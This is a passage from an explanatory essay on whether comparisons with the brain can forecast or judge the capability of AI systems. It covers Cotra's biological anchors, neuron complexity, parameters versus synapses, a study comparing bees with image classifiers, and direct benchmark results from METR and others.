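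This number describes running such a system, and training it takes far more computation. To estimate how much, Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which comes to about 10^24 operations at 10^15 FLOP/s over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). The largest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these two, in which an artificial network of roughly brain-like size learns from an amount of data that depends on its size and on how long it takes to tell whether an action worked. Cotra then projected when falling chip prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the training affordable, and put the probability at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by around 2050.

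The forecast does not assume that anyone will simulate neurons, so the size of a surrogate network matters only if it changes the estimate of how much computation a brain's abilities require. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, and training data had to grow in proportion to the size of the system, training would take a million times as much computation. This would delay the forecast date by only six years if the effective computation available for the largest training runs, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew tenfold a year. With threefold growth, the delay would be almost 13 years.

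Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn very little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for roughly bounding the date than for pinpointing it.

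In 2022 Cotra moved the forecast's median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI that automates its own research seemed sufficient to transform the world and easier to train than the original report had assumed. The brain estimate was not the main reason for the change.

Later evidence pointed to a different error, in Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that for language models this had been happening about every eight months. Over six years, halving every eight months reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 500, compared with about 5 for halving every two and a half years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the blogger Scott Alexander credited Cotra with recognizing how much progress would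 come from more computation, but concluded that the forecast's central date was too late, mainly because Cotra had underestimated improvements in algorithms.

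## What comparisons with brains can say about the capability of AI systems

Cotra's forecast uses the brain to estimate when AI might match people. Other writers use it to judge AI systems that already exist, and argue that machines made of simple units must fall far short of a brain made of complicated neurons. The full argument runs as follows:

1. A biological neuron computes more than an artificial unit.
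2. Brains use the extra computation for thinking.
3. A system's capability depends on how much computation it does in total.
4. Therefore, an AI system with as many units as a brain has neurons is less capable than the brain.

The biologist Brian J. Ford drew an extreme conclusion of this kind in a 2010 New Scientist article, quoted in Mind Matters' *Even the axons in our nerve cells are “smart PCs”* (2019). He wrote that the brain may be "a trillion times more capable than we imagine", which would make "artificial intelligence" a "grandiose misnomer". The cognitive scientist Jim Davies was more careful in Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), an article about the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a pyramidal cell. He concluded that if many neurons are themselves deep networks, the brain has much more computing power than scientists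 had thought.

Others conclude only that AI could improve by becoming more like the brain. In the university's press release on the comparison of human and rat neurons, Steigman (2026) suggests building AI from units that are "computationally deep". Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) makes a similar suggestion about the brain's great variety of cells. Both suggestions could be good advice even if today's systems were already as capable as people.

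Ford's conclusion doesn't follow, however much computation neurons do. We know what brains are capable of from what people do, and a discovery about dendrites doesn't change that. If neurons do 1,000 times as much computation as scientists thought, then the brain uses 1,000 times as much computation to achieve the same things. Either human abilities need more computation than expected, which would be bad news for AI developers, or the brain uses far more than it needs. The complexity of a neuron doesn't show which is true.

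### Whether brains use the difference

The claim that a neuron computes more than a plain artificial unit is well supported, at least for detailed models of pyramidal cells. It is much less clear that thinking depends on this extra computation. Byrnes's comparison with transistors illustrates that a part can have complicated behaviour that the whole system doesn't use.

The best new evidence that animals do use it comes from Losonczy's recordings in the hippocampus of mice, described in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*. The mice ran on wheels through virtual environments in search of rewards. In familiar environments, the dendrites' activity generally matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, while some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity. In an entirely new environment,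 some dendrites represented the new location first, and the cell body did so only after repeated exploration.

These dendrites contained information that was not yet, or no longer, in the cell's output. Losonczy suggests that the dendrites may serve as local memory devices. But the recordings don't show whether the mice would have found rewards less efficiently without the dendrites' separate activity. To find out, researchers would have to suppress that activity while leaving the cell body's response to its other inputs intact, and then test how well the mice learn.

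Losonczy also suspects that the branching hierarchy of dendrites gives the brain more power than extra single-processor neurons would. But counting branches instead of cells may change the comparison with AI only moderately. In Eyal and colleagues' models, a human pyramidal cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes. If each of the cortex's 13 billion pyramidal cells counts as 25 units, the total is about 325 billion. This would make the brain larger than it seemed, but it would not put the brain's abilities out of reach of artificial networks, which can also have more units.

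### Whether capability depends on total computation

More computation usually makes an artificial network more capable if the design and the quality of the data stay the same. When designs differ, a system that uses far more computation can still be worse at a task. A computer adds two six-digit numbers with one operation, while a person takes a couple of seconds, during which the brain performs about 2 × 10^15 operations by Carlsmith's central estimate. If only a millionth of those operations went into the addition, that would still be two billion.

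The number of units is an even worse guide to capability. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers with 53,248 gated units each, or about 6.7 million units. A honeybee has about a million neurons. If each unit counted as one neuron, the model would have about as many neurons as seven honeybees, yet it can write computer programs and translate between languages.

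One reason is that these units are large, with about 33,000 incoming weights each, roughly as many as a human pyramidal cell has synapses. A model with 86 billion such units, one for each neuron in a human brain, would have about 10,000 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built a model that large, so the conclusion that an AI system with as many units as a brain has neurons would be less capable is about a hypothetical system.

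### Parameters and synapses

People who compare AI systems with brains often prefer to match parameters with synapses. Learning changes both, and both largely determine how much computation the system does. Counting synapses instead of neurons also keeps the cerebellum, with its many tiny neurons, from counting for more than the cortex.

*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) multiplies the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron to get 16 trillion synapses, about 90 times the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The figure of 1,000 is deliberately low and round, and at 30,000 synapses per neuron the total would be 480 trillion.

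The essay also points out that only a small part of the brain specializes in language. If that part were 1% of the cortex, it would have 160 billion synapses, slightly fewer than the number of parameters in GPT-3. But a language model also answers questions about history and medicine, and a person needs much more than the language areas to do that, so it is hard to say which part of a brain to compare the model with.

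Matching parameters with synapses also hides several differences:

- **Precision.** Developers often store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits, while a synapse's effect varies from one spike to the next. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a ratio of about 56. If each synapse stores 1 bit and each parameter 8, the ratio of stored bits is only 7. At 5 bits per synapse, it is 35.
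- **Speed.** A synapse receives at most about one spike a second on average. A model uses its parameters again for every piece of text it produces. If it has a trillion parameters, uses all of them each time and produces 50 pieces a second, it performs 10^14 operations a second. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, one spike a second and one operation per spike also performs 10^14.
- **Reuse.** An image network can apply a filter of nine weights at 1,000 places in an image. A brain would need about 9,000 synapses for this, because a synapse can't work in two places.
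- **Other storage.** The strength of a synapse leaves out where it sits on the dendrite, the slower chemical states of the cell and the choice of which cells to connect. If each synapse could have joined any of 1,000 cells, this choice alone could hold up to 10 bits.

A commenter on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that the brain's effective number of parameters is much lower than its number of synapses, because each synapse can use only local signals and many may therefore stay close to their random starting values. The essay's author replied that a language model's parameters also start out random, and asked why the brain should be worse at training its connections. The answer depends on how the brain learns, which can't be determined by counting synapses.

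### Hinton's argument from stored knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023) that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any person. He took this to suggest that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

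Hinton went further in a panel discussion recorded in October 2023 by CBMM, a research centre at MIT (CBMM, 2023). He said that digital systems are probably a better form of intelligence, but one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy. He said he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but no longer did.

He still credited neuroscience with important ideas, including the ReLU, which two researchers had told him was a better model of a neuron than the sigmoid. The ReLU is also simpler to compute than the sigmoid, so copying the brain more closely doesn't have to mean building richer, more complicated units.

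Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of Hinton's views, objected in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that connections in brains and in artificial networks are too different to compare. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and what a connection does depends partly on the type. This is a good reason to distrust the ratio of 100 to 1. But if a synapse can store more than a parameter, the brain can store even more knowledge than Hinton assumed, which makes it harder to explain why a person knows fewer facts than an AI system.

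Marcus also objected to calling what chatbots have "knowledge". One chatbot wrote that Elon Musk had died in a car crash, and another that Marcus owned a chicken called Henrietta. Some could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Pfeiffer but could not identify her son. These examples come from the chatbots of 2023, but Marcus is right that a fair count should subtract false statements and give less credit for facts that a system can use in only one direction. Even after that correction, a large language model probably has more facts about more subjects than any person.

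A stronger reply is that the model was trained on far more text than a person can read. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 330 million words in 30 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 30,000 times as much. A person who has never read about a battle can't remember its date, however well the brain learns. On the same panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, and said it contained more information than anyone had realized.

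Brains also have far more connections relative to their experience than language models have parameters relative to their training text. After 30 years, or about a billion seconds, a brain has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. A system with few parameters and a vast amount of text has to store its knowledge compactly, while a system with plenty of connections and little experience gains more from learning quickly. Hinton's comparison is therefore good evidence that language models store a lot of text-based knowledge per parameter, but weak evidence that their learning method would do better with a brain's many connections and limited experience.

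Researchers still disagree about how good the brain's learning method is. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) sets three requirements for an explanation of learning in the cortex. The proposed method must approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm, it must run on circuits known to exist, and the explanation must describe in detail how each mechanism works. If such an explanation is correct, local learning need not be much weaker than the method used in AI.

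### Bees and image classifiers

A more informative test is to give an animal and an artificial network similar tasks, then compare their accuracy and the computation they use. Eleni Shor tried this in 2021 as an intern at Open Philanthropy and posted the results under the username guicost in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*.

For the bees, Shor relied on an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then tested them with new pictures, where the correct choice matched the sample only in category (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). The bees had never practised matching by category, but still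 chose correctly about 60% of the time.

Shor compared them with an image classifier that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. The classifier was trained on other categories, then had to sort small photographs into five new categories, given one example of each.

| | Bees | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Categories to choose from | 4 | 5 |
| Correct choices | about 60% | 72.8% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |
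| Estimated operations per image | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |

Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories. She estimated their computation with Carlsmith's method, using a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gave 1.3 × 10^10 operations a second for the whole brain. She counted only the third of the brain that she took to handle most vision and learning, and guessed that each choice took five seconds.

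By these estimates, bees use about 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier, but the classifier's figure is probably too low. Shor scaled that figure from a similar network by depth and image size, and noted that a direct calculation would be more accurate. Lee and colleagues' network has four blocks of layers that widen from 64 to 640 channels. Counting the operations in these layers gives about 5 × 10^8 per image, which reduces the ratio to 40. The figure for bees is even less certain. Carlsmith's lowest assumptions give about 3 × 10^8 operations per choice, fewer than the classifier uses, and his highest give about 2 × 10^12.

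More complex neurons would make the bees look less efficient without making them look more capable. If imitating each bee neuron took as much computation as the small ELM neuron, a single choice would take about 3 × 10^13 operations, and the bees would still be right 60% of the time.

The comparison favours the classifier in other ways, as Shor acknowledged. Lee and colleagues built it for this kind of task, while a bee also has to fly, navigate and find food. The AI researcher Rohin Shah added that a bee may recognize the right picture but fly elsewhere. He guessed that a fair comparison between a person and a future AI system would reduce Shor's factor of 1,000 to about 20. The calculation also leaves out the computation used to train the classifier, which needed far more examples than bees did to learn the task.

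Still pictures may put bees at a further disadvantage. Technology Networks' *Bees could teach AI how to better recognize patterns* describes a University of Sheffield model of the bee brain in which flight movements produce signals that help the bee recognize patterns. A bee outside the laboratory can inspect a flower while flying toward it, but the classifier receives one fixed image.

Despite these problems, comparing systems on matched tasks is more useful than counting their parts, because it measures what each system achieves. Shor's study suggests that a small network can do about as well as a bee on one visual task without using more computation, but it doesn't show that the network could do the other things a bee does.

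### Testing AI systems directly

Researchers can test whether an AI system can do a task without estimating the brain's computing power. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

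Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of these problems, and Epoch AI said the tier was too easy to distinguish between leading models.

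OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of these models, but there is no sign that their units resemble pyramidal cells. Open models of the same general kind consist of weighted sums, gates and attention. The results therefore show that systems made of simple units can do work that takes skilled people hours and solve problems that challenge professional mathematicians, so any argument from the complexity of neurons that they can't must contain a mistake.

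The tests cover only some human abilities. METR's tasks are mostly technical work on a computer, and success half the time would be unacceptable in many jobs. A commenter on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* objects to calling a model superhuman based on its FrontierMath score, because the problems come from many fields and a model may win through breadth while specialists remain better in their own fields. The commenter still trusts extrapolations from METR's measurements more than general arguments about what kind of intelligence models have.

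The results also don't show that AI systems learn as efficiently as people. Hinton argued on the CBMM panel that critics had unfairly compared a student, who already knows a great deal, with a network that starts from nothing. He said that a student and a trained language model differ much less in how efficiently they learn a new task from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% for AI systems when the test was released in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

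Hinton's point explains how a trained model can learn a new task quickly, but training the model takes far more text than a person ever reads. Evolution also gives people a head start, though a limited one. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it holds at most six billion bits, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

Energy is another open question. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours of chip time. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, as much as some 4,000 human brains use in their first 30 years. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Complex neurons may help explain why the brain needs so little energy, for example because dendrites combine signals without sending them along an axon.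 But neurons also save energy by firing rarely and storing information where they use it, and engineers could copy both features with simple units.

### Comparing activity instead of parts

Researchers can also study whether a network and a brain represent things in similar ways, and they don't have to decide how many units equal one neuron. In one common method, people look at a series of images in a brain scanner, and a network processes the same images. The researchers then look for weights W that predict the brain's responses from the network's activity:

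b ≈ W × a

Here a is the list of activations in one layer of the network, and b is the list of responses at different places in the brain. The researchers fit W on some of the images and test its predictions on the rest. Each place in a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each prediction can draw on every unit in the layer, so no unit stands for a particular neuron.

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that the activity of trained image networks reliably matches the order of processing in the visual cortex. It also reports that, when analyzed with the same method, the error signals that backpropagation sends through a network during training do not match this order in the same way. A network can therefore end up with representations like the brain's even if it learned them differently.

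A close match is weak evidence that the network is capable. Two systems can respond similarly to photographs even if only one can use what it sees to plan a route. The fitted weights also make a match easier to find, because they can be large for whatever part of the network's activity happens to predict the brain's response and near zero for the rest.

Researchers can also compare a network with a brain region without fitting weights. They measure how different the network's responses are for every pair of images, do the same for the brain region, and compare the two sets of differences. If both respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a car, their representations agree on those three images. Because the method compares only these differences, the network could have a hundred units and the brain region a hundred million neurons.
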